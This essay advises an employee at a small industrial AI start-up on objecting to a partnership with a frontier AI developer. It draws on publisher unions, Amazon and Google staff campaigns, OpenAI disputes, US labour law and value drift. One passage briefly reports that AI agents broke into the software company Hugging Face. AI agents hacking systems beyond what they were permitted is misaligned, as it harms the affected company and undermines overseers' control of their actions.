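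A threat to leave can backfire even if it is sincere. The founders may start looking for a replacement or stop sharing drafts of the contract, and either would weaken the employee's position. If the employee is bluffing and stays after the founders refuse, the founders will discount the next objection too. 80,000 Hours advises employees to pick their battles, which here means bringing up leaving only over the one or two items in the table that they couldn't accept.

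Turner hoped that Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, would tell the chief executive that he couldn't stay if Google signed the contract, and then add "Help me stay." Asking for help makes the threat a problem they can solve together. Because the contract contained no binding limits, Turner guesses that Dean never made such a threat, but he could have made it and Google could have refused. A later note in the essay says that Dean left in August 2026 and that no public information links his departure to the deal. If he did leave because of the deal, setting a clear condition before Google signed would have had a better chance of changing it than leaving afterward.

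### Suppliers outside the largest companies

In 2023, people on the forum suggested smaller cloud companies, including Vast.ai, a marketplace for spare graphics chips, and Lambda. Such companies still exist, but some now have close ties to frontier AI developers. In 2025, Lambda agreed to supply Microsoft under a multibillion-dollar contract, and its competitor CoreWeave signed contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion. General hosting companies in Europe, such as OVHcloud and Hetzner, probably have weaker ties to frontier developers. A start-up that mainly runs its own small image models may need nothing more than these hosts offer. Strict industrial customers might object to Vast.ai, however cheap it is, because it runs work on strangers' machines.

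If the founders also want general models, the firm can download some and run them on computers it owns or rents. Mistral, a French developer, has released models for download. The firm would download the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The largest downloadable models have about a trillion weights. At one byte each, these take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which requires at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. That is a lot of hardware for a small company, but it could rent the chips by the hour.

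A downloadable model can be worth using even if it is weaker than the leading closed ones. Suppose it costs a tenth as much to run as a closed model and passes 65% of the firm's test tasks, while the closed model passes 85%. Each task it passes then costs about an eighth as much. That is attractive if the firm can easily spot the failures, but much less so if a missed fault could injure someone. An employee who wants distance from the race should also ask where the model will run, because if the firm runs it on AWS, the firm is still paying Amazon, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

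Some people who fear advanced AI consider releasing a model openly worse than selling access to it. Nobody can recall a model once others have copied it, anyone can try to remove its safeguards, and rival developers can build on it. A good free model also pushes companies that charge for theirs to stay ahead. On this view, a start-up that adopts a downloadable model encourages a practice that speeds up the race to build advanced AI.

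The reply is that the model has already been released, and one more download gives the developer neither money nor data. Free models may also slow closed developers by making it harder for them to charge enough to fund their next training run. Nobody knows which effect is larger. A download by a company this small hardly matters, but a joint announcement or a steady supply of improvements to the developer might. The employee can accept using the free model and still object to both of these.

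### When a small firm really has no choice

The commenter who told the employee they had no choice was making a prediction about competition. That prediction is true only if a large developer's general model is clearly better at something customers pay for, rivals can use it, customers are willing to switch, and no cheaper or downloadable model is good enough.

The start-up could have checked much of this in a few weeks. It had labelled images that outside models had probably never seen, so it could have tested several models on a few hundred of them, under terms that barred the suppliers from keeping them. If its own model missed 2% of faults and the best general model missed 1%, a customer inspecting 10,000 faulty parts a year would miss 100 fewer with the general model. Some customers would change suppliers for that. Others would need a new safety approval first, or have sites without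 a reliable connection, and these obstacles would slow the rival as well.

If the general model won by a wide margin, the commenter would be right about the core product, and refusing to use the model could put the start-up out of business. The commenter's case is weaker for the gaps in the product range that the founders hoped to fill, since the start-up wasn't yet earning anything there. Even in the worst case, competition would only force the start-up to buy access to the model, not to hand over its images or lend out its engineers.

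### A sample set of requests

In 2023, the employee could have taken something like this to the founders, and offered to do the comparison of suppliers themselves:

- Before any talks about a close partnership, get prices from two smaller cloud companies and run part of the workload with one of them for a month.
- If a large provider is still the best choice, sign for one year as an ordinary customer, with a minimum commitment of no more than half the expected computing bill and freedom to use competitors.
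- Name the product images, customer files and staff messages in the contract, and forbid the partner to train on them without the company's written consent.
- Lend no engineers to work on the partner's general models.
- Review the contract four months before it renews, with the employee in the room.
- Keep the employee on image recognition.

The employee should open with the first request and hold out longest for the terms on data and engineers. The founders could grant both and still get their computing at a discount.

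Managers might also grant the conditions in name only. A non-exclusive contract leaves little room for other suppliers if the minimum commitment uses up nearly the whole computing budget. A review in November comes too late if the firm had to give notice in October. A ban on training may not cover feedback and usage records, or may refer to a policy that the partner can rewrite. Google's Pentagon contract stated that the AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner considered the wording non-binding. Google also had no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

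Verbal assurances deserve even less trust. Senior managers told Turner for weeks that Google wouldn't sign, and they may well have believed it. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI, but the team reportedly never got it. This is why 80,000 Hours recommends judging companies by costly actions, such as spending and contracts, more than by statements.

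Delay is harder to recognise as a refusal than a plain no. In the 2009 study of repeated objections, employees tended to keep raising an issue when supervisors put them off, and to give up when the response was clearly unfavourable. An employee could spend months in friendly meetings while the lawyers finish the contract. Burris, in UT News' *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009), recommends formal, transparent follow-up to employees' suggestions. At a start-up, a founder could email the employee to say which terms the company will ask the partner for, who will ask, and when the employee will see the reply. If the founders won't do even that, the employee should assume the deal is going ahead on the partner's terms.

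## Objecting together with colleagues

Founders can treat one person's objection as a personal quirk and move that person to another project. That stops working if half the engineers who would build the joint product object. Acting as a group also spreads the risk of annoying the boss, and in the United States it can bring legal protection that a lone objector lacks.

### Two publishers and OpenAI

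The closest published parallel to the start-up's situation comes from journalism. On May 29, 2024, The Atlantic and Vox Media, which then owned New York Magazine, Vox and The Verge, announced partnerships with OpenAI. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reports that both publishers licensed their archives for training AI models and let OpenAI use their current articles to answer questions in ChatGPT, with credit and links. In return, they could build products with OpenAI's technology and were presumably paid, though nobody disclosed how much. The Atlantic's product team also agreed to give OpenAI feedback and ideas for presenting news. These were close ties because they combined a data licence with some joint product work.

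In NewsGuild of New York's *The Atlantic Union alarmed, demands answers after licensing, product deal with OpenAI* (2024), the magazine's unionised staff said they had largely learned from outside sources that the magazine had agreed to license their work. When they asked about the terms, both The Atlantic and OpenAI refused to answer and pointed them to the same outside reporting. The staff demanded to see the terms and hold a company-wide meeting.

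New York Magazine's union proposed standards for the use of AI in March, while negotiating a new contract, and repeatedly asked for a reply. According to NewsGuild of New York's *New York Magazine Union demands transparency on Vox Media’s OpenAI partnership* (2024), the union got "excuses and delays" for more than two months, and then management told staff about a partnership they hadn't known was under consideration. Employees who are waiting for an answer about AI should therefore also ask whether the company is negotiating with an AI developer.

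Later in 2024, dozens of unionised Atlantic staff signed a letter to the chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, and the editor-in-chief. Dupré's *The Atlantic's Staff Is Furious About Its Deal With OpenAI* quotes their complaints that ChatGPT was inventing links to its partners' publications, including The Atlantic, and sending readers to other sites' summaries of the magazine's reporting. They also objected that OpenAI had demanded reporters' notes in its legal fight with The New York Times. The signatories accepted that AI might have a place at the magazine, but wanted a say in how it affected their work, and asked management for "a meaningful proposal on AI" in the contract negotiations.

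These journalists were worried about jobs, copyright and accuracy. Colleagues may find it harder to share an employee's fear of human extinction. The journalists could also criticise the deal in their employer's own pages. GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* reports that The Atlantic's technology editor, Damon Beres, called it a "devil's bargain" there. A software engineer who posted the same thing on the company's website would probably be fired.

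### What the unions won

On January 30, 2025, New York Magazine's union told management that 97% of its members had pledged to walk off the job if there was no new contract. The two sides reached a tentative three-year agreement by February 11. NewsGuild of New York's *Unionized New York Magazine staff reach contract deal with magazine, Vox Media* (2025) lists these AI terms:

- limits on the company's use of AI, including openness about editorial uses and protection of members' editorial voices and likenesses
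- no layoffs due solely to AI
- four extra weeks of severance pay for layoffs due partly to AI

Nieman Lab (2025), quoting The Hollywood Reporter, linked these demands to the OpenAI deal. The union had raised the issue of AI two months before the announcement, so the deal probably made an existing demand more urgent. Members were also bargaining over pay, so it's impossible to tell how many would have walked out over AI alone.

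A separate union at the same company, representing 250 staff at Vox, The Verge and other sites, won the fullest terms. Its members authorised a strike and then unanimously ratified a contract in June 2025. According to the Writers Guild of America East's *WGA East Members at Vox Media Ratify New Union Contract* (2025), the company may not lay anyone off solely because of generative AI. It must put AI-generated material through normal editorial review and tell readers about it. Employees can decline a credit on anything made with AI, and management must give reasonable notice before introducing a tool that would meaningfully affect them.

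At The Atlantic, more than two years of bargaining ended in tentative first contracts for both of the union's units. NewsGuild, the national union, announced that editorial staff would get oversight of any AI that does editorial work and limits on its use. The terms also included disclosure standards, a ban on deepfakes and four extra weeks of severance for AI-related layoffs. Journalists at TIME, another OpenAI partner, ratified a contract with AI protections in May 2026, although their union had just over 50 members (NewsGuild of New York, *NewsGuild of NY–represented journalists at TIME win new contract*, 2026).

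These are real gains, and a union can enforce them. In late 2025, an arbitrator found that Politico had broken its union contract by launching AI products without the notice and human oversight it had promised. But the word "solely" leaves a large gap. After the New York Magazine agreement, Vox Media laid off staff in May and August 2025 and again in January 2026, according to AdExchanger's *What Remains Of Vox Media Is Getting Bought By Penske Media Corp*. AI may have had nothing to do with those cuts, but an employer can nearly always cite another reason, such as falling advertising revenue.

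None of the terms the unions announced gives staff a say over licensing. Even the notice clause at Vox Media covers only new tools, and a company can license its archive to a developer without introducing any. An employee worried mainly about what the developer does with the data would have gained very little from these contracts.

### Whether the deals changed

Neither publisher appears to have announced any change to its OpenAI deal. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list that a public relations firm updated in late November 2026, still describes both as multi-year agreements with undisclosed terms. This is weak evidence that the deals are unchanged, because the parties could have amended a confidential contract without announcing it.

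In Masters of Scale's *How to save a magazine*, Thompson recalled that the deal brought him "the most hate and the most anger internally" but said he had never doubted it. He did hold a company-wide meeting, as the union had asked, and described his own performance there as "quite aggressive".

The staff's anger may have affected later deals more than this one. A newsletter, *The Atlantic's "Deal with the Devil" Carries a Warning for Every Leader*, quotes Thompson as wishing he had introduced the agreement differently and had made deals with every AI company. He thought the magazine had missed opportunities "because of all the anger over AI". The newsletter gives no source for the quotation. If the quotation is accurate, the staff didn't stop the contract but did discourage management from signing more like it, which would be a partial success for anyone who wants developers to get less data.

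A change of owner could affect Vox Media's AI licensing deal more than anything its staff did. James Murdoch's holding company, Lupa Systems, bought New York Magazine, Vox and the podcast network in July 2026 (Lupa Systems, 2026), and Penske Media agreed to buy the other publications. Penske had sued Google the year before over AI summaries of its journalism, so it may be less keen on AI partnerships than the managers who signed the deal.

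### Amazon's employees

Amazon trains its own models, and in late 2025 it was one of Anthropic's largest investors. That November, employees published an open letter to the chief executive, Andy Jassy, warning that the company's "all-costs-justified, warp-speed approach" to AI would do great damage to democracy, jobs and the earth. They wanted Amazon to power its data centres with new renewable energy and not let its AI be used for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. They also asked for "ethical AI working groups", which LeadDev's *Amazon employees demand a voice in AI decisions amid layoff fears* (2025) describes as a way to give employees a voice in how Amazon uses AI.

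By December 1 the letter had 1,039 signatures, according to *'Warp-Speed AI Approach Will Do Staggering Damage To Jobs & Earth'* (Kanchwala, 2025). The signatories included software engineers, warehouse staff and people who build AI systems. Amazon employs about 1.5 million people, so roughly one in 1,500 had signed. Signing anonymously protected them, but Jassy couldn't tell whether the company risked losing anyone important.

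*Amazon Employees Say Its AI Strategy Threatens Jobs and the Environment* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Amazon responded by defending its climate and AI investments. There is no sign that it set up the working groups. Three months later it committed $50 billion to OpenAI. The letter hadn't asked Amazon to avoid such investments, but the commitment showed that the company was not slowing down.

The same group of employees had done better with an earlier campaign. In 2019, more than 8,000 of them signed a letter, under their own names, about Amazon's effect on the climate. Their demands included cutting emissions, ending the use of fossil fuels and no longer helping oil companies find new deposits (Fortune, 2020). That September, the day before a planned walkout, Amazon promised to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040, but it kept the oil companies as customers.

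In 2020, Amazon fired two of the campaign's leaders, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, saying they had repeatedly broken its internal policies. The labour board's staff found merit in their complaint that the firings were illegal retaliation. Amazon settled in 2021, agreeing to pay their lost wages and to tell employees that it could not fire them for organising.

Management at both Amazon and the publishers made concessions about the company's own conduct but kept the business partner. A promise about 2040 emissions or severance pay costs little now, whereas dropping a partner means losing revenue immediately.

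### Project Maven and how long a win lasts

Google's employees got their company to give up a contract. In 2017, Google had agreed to help the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. When the work became widely known inside the company in early 2018, employees sent a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for warfare. About 4,000 employees eventually signed it, and around a dozen resigned.

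In June 2018, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published a set of AI principles, which ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. That October it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

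The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, reportedly including Palantir. Objectors who wanted no part in the project had succeeded, but those who wanted to stop the military from using AI on drone footage had not.

The success lasted several years, but Google removed its ban on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, six years and eight months after publishing it. In April 2026, it signed the classified Pentagon contract that Alex Turner had tried to change. By then Google's leaders had much stronger reasons to want military work, including competition from other AI developers, and the earlier protest hadn't given employees any lasting power over such decisions. Some employees have kept organising, including Sofia Liguori at Google DeepMind.

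Google's principles were vulnerable because they were company policy, which executives could rewrite without asking anyone. A union contract is harder to change while it runs, but the publishers' contracts last only three years. For the start-up, the most durable form is probably a clause in the partnership contract itself. If the contract forbids the partner to train on the company's images, a later management team would have to sign an amendment to allow it, and employees would have another chance to object.

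A delay of nearly seven years can still matter a lot to someone worried about race dynamics. If people need time to learn how to control advanced AI, keeping a company's data and engineers out of the race for that long helps, even if the company eventually joins.

### Staff at the developers

In 2026, employees of the AI developers got faster results than any of these groups. In July, 1,224 of them, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI progress (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). The letter was easier for an employer to tolerate because it asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown.

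The signatories were asking the government to act, so it is hard to say what they won from their own companies. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers and other employees say they helped move the company away from resisting regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's positions came from what it was seeing in its own technology. That technology included AI agents that had broken into the software company Hugging Face that summer. The hack contributed to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and it would have put pressure on OpenAI even without a petition.

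Employees' influence is clearer in a dispute over political money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes restrictive AI rules, and planned to give another $25 million. In May 2026, employees pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to clarify the company's links with the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1, OpenAI published a post saying it didn't direct the group or have any view of its operations. Some researchers who had criticised the group were pleased.

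Transformer found that the post did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up the group, or that the director of an affiliated organisation had described OpenAI as one of its funders. OpenAI denied being a funder and said Lehane was no longer involved. Employees who win a public statement should check what it omits.

At the end of September, news broke that the Brockmans had backed out of the second donation. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Brockman said the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and credits the staff with the reversal. That is plausible, since employees had complained for months and it's hard to see who else at the company the donation would have distracted.

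The group kept the first $25 million. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported in late October that the group was still spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races. Researchers had cut off one source of money, but the group had others, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, who had given it $50 million.

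### Three firings and two accounts

In early October, within days of that news, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had more than once violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluation group. The researchers called this a pretext. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* gives both accounts.

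Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records. He said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for work and hadn't been able to get the IT department to remove it.

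The three published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and support open discussion of safety. They warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. An unnamed research leader replied in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without revealing more sensitive information or exposing itself to a lawsuit. But if it had a strong case, it could have given the researchers written reasons in private, and they say it gave Korbak none. Both accounts could also be partly true, because a company tired of a critic may enforce a rule it usually ignores.

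Employees elsewhere can draw the same lesson from either account. People who plan to object should be unusually careful with confidential material, even if their colleagues are careless. They should ask for access they no longer need to be removed, and keep a copy of the request if nobody acts on it. They should also get written permission before discussing the employer's business with outsiders.

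### Why scarce researchers have leverage

Curi attributes the influence of the developers' staff to their scarcity. Very few people can advance the most capable models, and in 2025 some of them got pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives of AI companies must take safety seriously and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

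To estimate roughly how much difference this makes, suppose a dispute makes each of 20 elite researchers 5 percentage points more likely to leave, and losing one would cost the developer $50 million. The expected cost of ignoring them is then $50 million, twice the donation that Brockman cancelled. The donation was also his own money, so cancelling it cost OpenAI nothing.

Suppose that a dispute makes 60 magazine journalists 5 percentage points more likely to leave, and that each would cost $50,000 to replace. Ignoring them would have an expected cost of only $150,000. According to Everything-PR, OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year in 2024. A publisher that looked only at the money would take the deal and accept a few resignations. The staffing figures are invented, but the expected cost would have to be more than six times higher to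 exceed even the lowest offer.

The journalists' unions gained bargaining power by threatening to stop work together. A magazine can replace three writers over a few months, but it can't publish next week if nearly all of its staff stop work. Unionised journalists could therefore win terms that few of them could have won alone.

Most employees of AI-adjacent companies have neither rare skills nor a union. Even in journalism, only about one in six people working for a US news outlet belonged to a union in 2022, according to a survey that Columbia Journalism Review cites. Each of the start-up's engineers is replaceable, but in a company of under 100 people, perhaps five or six understand the image recognition software. If losing one costs $500,000, losing four in the same month would probably cost much more than $2 million, because hardly anyone would be left to train their replacements.

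### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. An employer may not fire, demote or threaten them for it. Two engineers who write a joint email about their working conditions are protected. So is one engineer who speaks for others or tries to get them to act together, but an engineer who complains only for themselves generally isn't. An employee has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which can order the employer to take the employee back and pay lost wages.

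The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, fire, discipline, assign or direct others, or whose recommendations on these matters carry real weight. Courts also exclude managers who help set company policy. Job titles don't determine who is excluded. The start-up employee was senior enough that the Act may well not have covered them. If so, the founders could legally have fired them for organising a protest, while the engineers who joined it would have kept whatever protection they had. A senior person should find out whether the Act covers them before signing anything.

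The law is less clear about objections to a business partner. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that employees may try to improve their situation through channels outside the workplace, such as politics. It added that some causes are too weakly connected to people's interests as employees to be protected. In the *Jefferson Standard* case (1953), technicians at a television station handed out leaflets during a contract dispute, attacking the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Court held that the station could fire them for disloyalty.

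These cases suggest that protection depends heavily on the reason employees give. "The partner will train its models on our messages, and we may have to work on them" is probably protected because it concerns working conditions. "The partner's models could kill everyone" probably isn't, because it concerns employees only as it concerns all human beings. Employees who hold both views can honestly include both in the letter, but they should make the first one prominent. A public attack on the partner that never mentions working conditions would be riskiest.

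In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. The workers complained to the labour board that their protest was about their working conditions. Google said they had disrupted its offices. So workers who object to a customer may have some legal protection, but they may lose it because of how they protest.

Employees who refuse the joint work but carry on with everything else may be staging a partial strike, which the Act doesn't protect. The Act does protect a full walkout over working conditions, although an employer can often hire permanent replacements for strikers who want better terms. The engineers would be safer asking for a right to decline the work than declining it.

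Labour law also helps explain why the journalists' unions won so little over the licences themselves. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Supreme Court ruled that the company didn't have to bargain with their union over the decision to end the contract, only over its effects on them. A publisher could probably argue that licensing its archive is the same kind of decision. The unions won severance pay, credits and notice of new tools, which all concern the effects of a decision.

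Even a good legal case can be slow. In early 2025, President Trump fired a member of the board, leaving it with too few members to issue decisions. The two Amazon organisers waited more than a year for their settlement. That is too long for someone with no savings, and the partnership would have gone ahead in the meantime.

### Acting together at a small company

At the start-up, the employee would do best to start with the few engineers who would have to prepare the data or work on the partner's models. They should talk in person or on their own phones, because a company can usually read messages sent on its own system. Colleagues who don't fear advanced AI may still object to sharing their messages or depending on one supplier. The group only needs to agree on what to ask for, so five people who want the same two clauses for different reasons are more useful than one who shares all the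 employee's fears.

People are often afraid to sign first. The group can get around this by agreeing not to show the founders the list until, say, four of the six engineers have signed. New York Magazine's pledge was also conditional, since members promised to walk out only if negotiations failed. The group doesn't need to tell the founders what losing four of the six would mean, because they can work that out.

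A group can also apply too much pressure. Founders who would have listened to a friend may feel ambushed by a petition, and a public letter about a company this small would mostly alarm its customers. The employee should therefore talk to the founders alone first, and bring colleagues in if the answer is vague or late. They shouldn't wait too long, though. The journalists began their protest after the contracts were signed, and nobody has reported a change to either contract.

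The table compares the main cases. It can't show how often such efforts succeed, because the press covers protests at famous companies and rarely hears about a few engineers quietly getting a clause changed.

| Case | Demand | Numbers | What changed | Known cost to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build technology for warfare | About 4,000 signatures, around a dozen resignations | Google let the contract lapse and banned weapons work until 2025 | The jobs of those who resigned |
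| Amazon, climate, 2019 | Cut emissions and stop helping oil companies find deposits | More than 8,000 signatures | A net-zero promise for 2040; oil customers stayed | Amazon fired two leaders, then settled |
| The Atlantic, 2024 onwards | Reveal the OpenAI terms, hold a meeting, agree AI protections | Dozens of signatures | A meeting and tentative limits on editorial AI; no known change to the deal | None reported |
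| New York Magazine, 2024–25 | Details of the OpenAI deal, AI standards, better pay | 97% of members pledged to walk out | Tentative AI protections and pay rises; no known change to the deal | None reported |
| Vox Media Union, 2025 | AI protections and better pay | 250 members, strike authorised | Ratified AI protections; no known change to the deal | None reported |
| Amazon, AI strategy, 2025 | Clean energy, a staff voice, limits on harmful uses | 1,039 signatures | Nothing reported | None reported; signatures anonymous |
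| Developers' staff, July 2026 | Government support for tools to pace AI | 1,224 signatures | OpenAI backed two state bills, for disputed reasons | None reported |
| OpenAI, political donations, 2026 | Clarify links with Leading the Future | Unknown | A public statement; Brockman cancelled $25 million | None clearly linked |
| OpenAI safety researchers, October 2026 | Keep working with outside evaluators and allow open discussion | 3 people | OpenAI said it agreed | All three had already lost their jobs, for disputed reasons |

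## Staying, and how the job may change you

Imagine that the start-up has signed. The founders kept the image data out of the contract and promised a review within a year, but the two companies will build a product together. The employee still dislikes the deal, though not enough to resign this month. By staying, they can hold the founders to those terms. But they will also work every day with people who gain from the partnership, which may change what they think of it.

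### What someone inside can do

In the 2022 forum discussion about safe employers, the participant who called AI progress a tragedy of the commons gave the boldest version of the advice to stay inside, arguing that people should work wherever they can get best at machine learning. This participant expected a small group of thoughtful people to solve alignment, and thought that better skills would make someone more likely to be one of them. The participant also argued that someone who refuses every AI job won't be present when a company is about to do something disastrous.

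Another participant replied that a competent person who joins such a company will almost certainly bring dangerous AI closer, and could learn the same skills elsewhere. A third compared it to joining the SS to reform it. That comparison assumes the harm is certain, which is what the participants disagreed about.

The 2025 essay for people considering jobs at AI developers lists what it would take to steer a developer from inside. You would have to gain influence without losing your own judgement, push the company to act against its commercial interests, and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. The essay says safety-minded people have already tried this and lost. One reader called this selective fatalism, arguing that a person who raised a developer's chance of building safe superintelligence from, say, 20% to 20.01% would have done something extraordinary.

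A second reader answered with some arithmetic. Suppose independent researchers would solve the problem with 80% probability if they had enough time, and that a solution from either side is enough. The problem then goes unsolved only if both the developer (80% likely to fail) and the independent researchers (20%) fail, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Raising the developer's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points lowers this by 0.002 points. But if the same person's work also speeds the developer up, and so cuts the independent researchers' chance by just 0.0025 points, that cancels the benefit. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows why people who agree that an insider helps with safety can still disagree about whether the insider should be there.

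Insiders have had mixed success in restraining their employers. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes Demis Hassabis on why he stopped negotiating for a structure that would keep DeepMind's AI safe whatever Google wanted. He decided it was better to earn Google's trust and be "at the table" when a safety question came up. Alex Turner questions what this has achieved, since Google's Pentagon contract contained no binding limits. Turner allows that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. He also reports that in February 2026, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though its official reason was a lack of resources. Insiders may find it easier to stop a project with one obvious use than a general contract whose uses nobody outside the customer will see. A start-up's partnership agreement is more like the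 general contract.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic prompted some people who had stayed at AI developers to press their executives for a pause. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Sam Altman then told OpenAI's staff the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and that Dario Amodei wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. The executives could see that many of their own researchers agreed with Coxon because those researchers hadn't all left years before. But it took a resignation to start the conversation. The promise to slow down if everyone else does also commits a company to very little.

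Brookings' *Researchers united* notes that a small number of committed employees can influence how a company develops a model, because building one takes many people. But leaders still control the budget, and some employees have resigned after finding they couldn't change the company's direction.

### How much of this applies to a small firm

In a much-discussed forum post from 2025, an advocate of halting AI development told everyone at the AI developers to quit. She argued that one worried person can't influence a company of a thousand that has investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, and that the company changes the person instead. But she thought trying had made some sense while the developers were small. The start-up has under 100 people and isn't competing to build frontier AI, so her main objection to influence from inside is much weaker there.

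The start-up employee can influence only the start-up's own decisions, though, such as whether to renew the contract, hand over data or lend out engineers. Nobody at Google or Amazon will ask them whether to release a model, so the hope of having a say when disaster looms gives them no reason to stay. If the start-up's next decision about the developer is eleven months away, an employee who stays for influence is staying for one meeting, and should prepare for it or find a better reason to stay.

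The warnings against working at a developer also apply less strongly here. When a reader asked about other companies that use AI heavily, the 2025 essay's writer said the advice was about work that brings superintelligence closer, and that there was nothing wrong with being paid to make ordinary useful things. One expert in the 80,000 Hours survey thought that work on rudimentary AI at a small laboratory was probably fine if it didn't advance the state of the art or undermine larger developers' efforts to prevent harm.

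For people who want to lobby from inside, another expert in the survey favoured taking a job that advances AI only if it was very senior, and opposed junior people doing so. A junior employee has little influence to offset the work they contribute and the effect the company has on them. The start-up employee is senior enough to meet this condition at their own firm, but a new graduate on the joint product team isn't and would need another reason to stay, such as learning a trade.

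Skills, savings and standing are good reasons to stay if the employee eventually uses them. Someone who has spent a year integrating a developer's models knows where they fail and what the developer's contracts require, and could take that knowledge to a regulator, an outside evaluator or the next company negotiating such a deal. One of the surveyed experts warned that in a comfortable job you can keep getting promoted and never start the work you meant to do. An employee who stays for these reasons should therefore set a date for starting that work.

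Staying in order to object also achieves nothing if the person keeps quiet. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had held back a concern about safety, capability or accuracy in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. A marketing agency ran the survey, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but anyone who stays to object should count how often they have done so.

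### Value drift

Value drift is a change in someone's views that comes from their surroundings and incentives, not from arguments they would endorse. The expert who advised only senior people to lobby from inside gave the best-known description of it. In that description, someone joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn machine learning, makes friends among the researchers and comes to admire what they build. Eventually they agree that the risk is overblown, though they never heard an argument for this that they would have accepted at the start.

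The expert said only that such a story wouldn't be surprising, not that they had seen it happen. A second expert, speaking from experience, said that people at companies that advance AI tend to believe alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that much of the reason was motivated reasoning and conformity. Part of the pattern must come from recruitment, since people who expect alignment to be easy are more willing to take the jobs. There seems to be no study that follows the same people before and after they join, so nobody knows how common value drift is.

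A participant in the 2022 discussion had noticed a similar effect with doctors. This person had chronic health problems, and for about 28 years they kept seeing doctors whose advice they knew was bad, as long as the doctors ordered the tests and drugs they asked for. They stopped after realising that the bad advice was changing their behaviour even when they had recognised it as bad immediately. Since they hadn't been able to stay independent of a doctor, they doubted that they could stay independent of an employer.

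Most people expect to do better than that. One person replying to the 2025 post suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them. This can't be true of everyone, because each act of influence has someone on the receiving end. A few persuasive people may still influence others much more than they are influenced, and at a start-up these are likely to be the founders.

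80,000 Hours doubts that people who join a leading developer will completely reverse their views, because the developers are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. At a company that sells software to heavy industry, colleagues may never mention these risks, so the employee is more likely to stop thinking about them than to be argued out of the fear. The start-up employee's close friends are also their colleagues, so few people in their life would notice the change.

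People can also keep the belief and stop acting on it. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Eevee, 2023) started an argument among effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. In a reply, Søren Elverlin recalled meeting, at a party, an Anthropic developer who put the chance of doom at 50%. The developer worked on making AI more capable and did not seem to have given safety much thought. One conversation proves little, but a person like this would pass any test based only on what they believed.

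Mrinank Sharma led a safety research team at Anthropic until he resigned in February 2026. The New Indian Express' *AI insiders warn of existential risks and human cost* quotes his farewell note, in which he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He had kept his values and blamed the difficulty on pressures inside organisations and in society at large. An employee checking for drift should therefore look at what they have done in the past six months as well as what they think.

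### A changed mind or a corrected one

The employee might also change their mind because their original view was wrong. Colleagues who use a developer's models every day may know things about them that worried outsiders don't, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that coworkers can improve your beliefs with good arguments. One participant in the 2022 discussion added that people who fear AI also put pressure on each other. Someone who hears only arguments for catastrophe from friends who expect them to be pessimistic may become more pessimistic than the evidence justifies.

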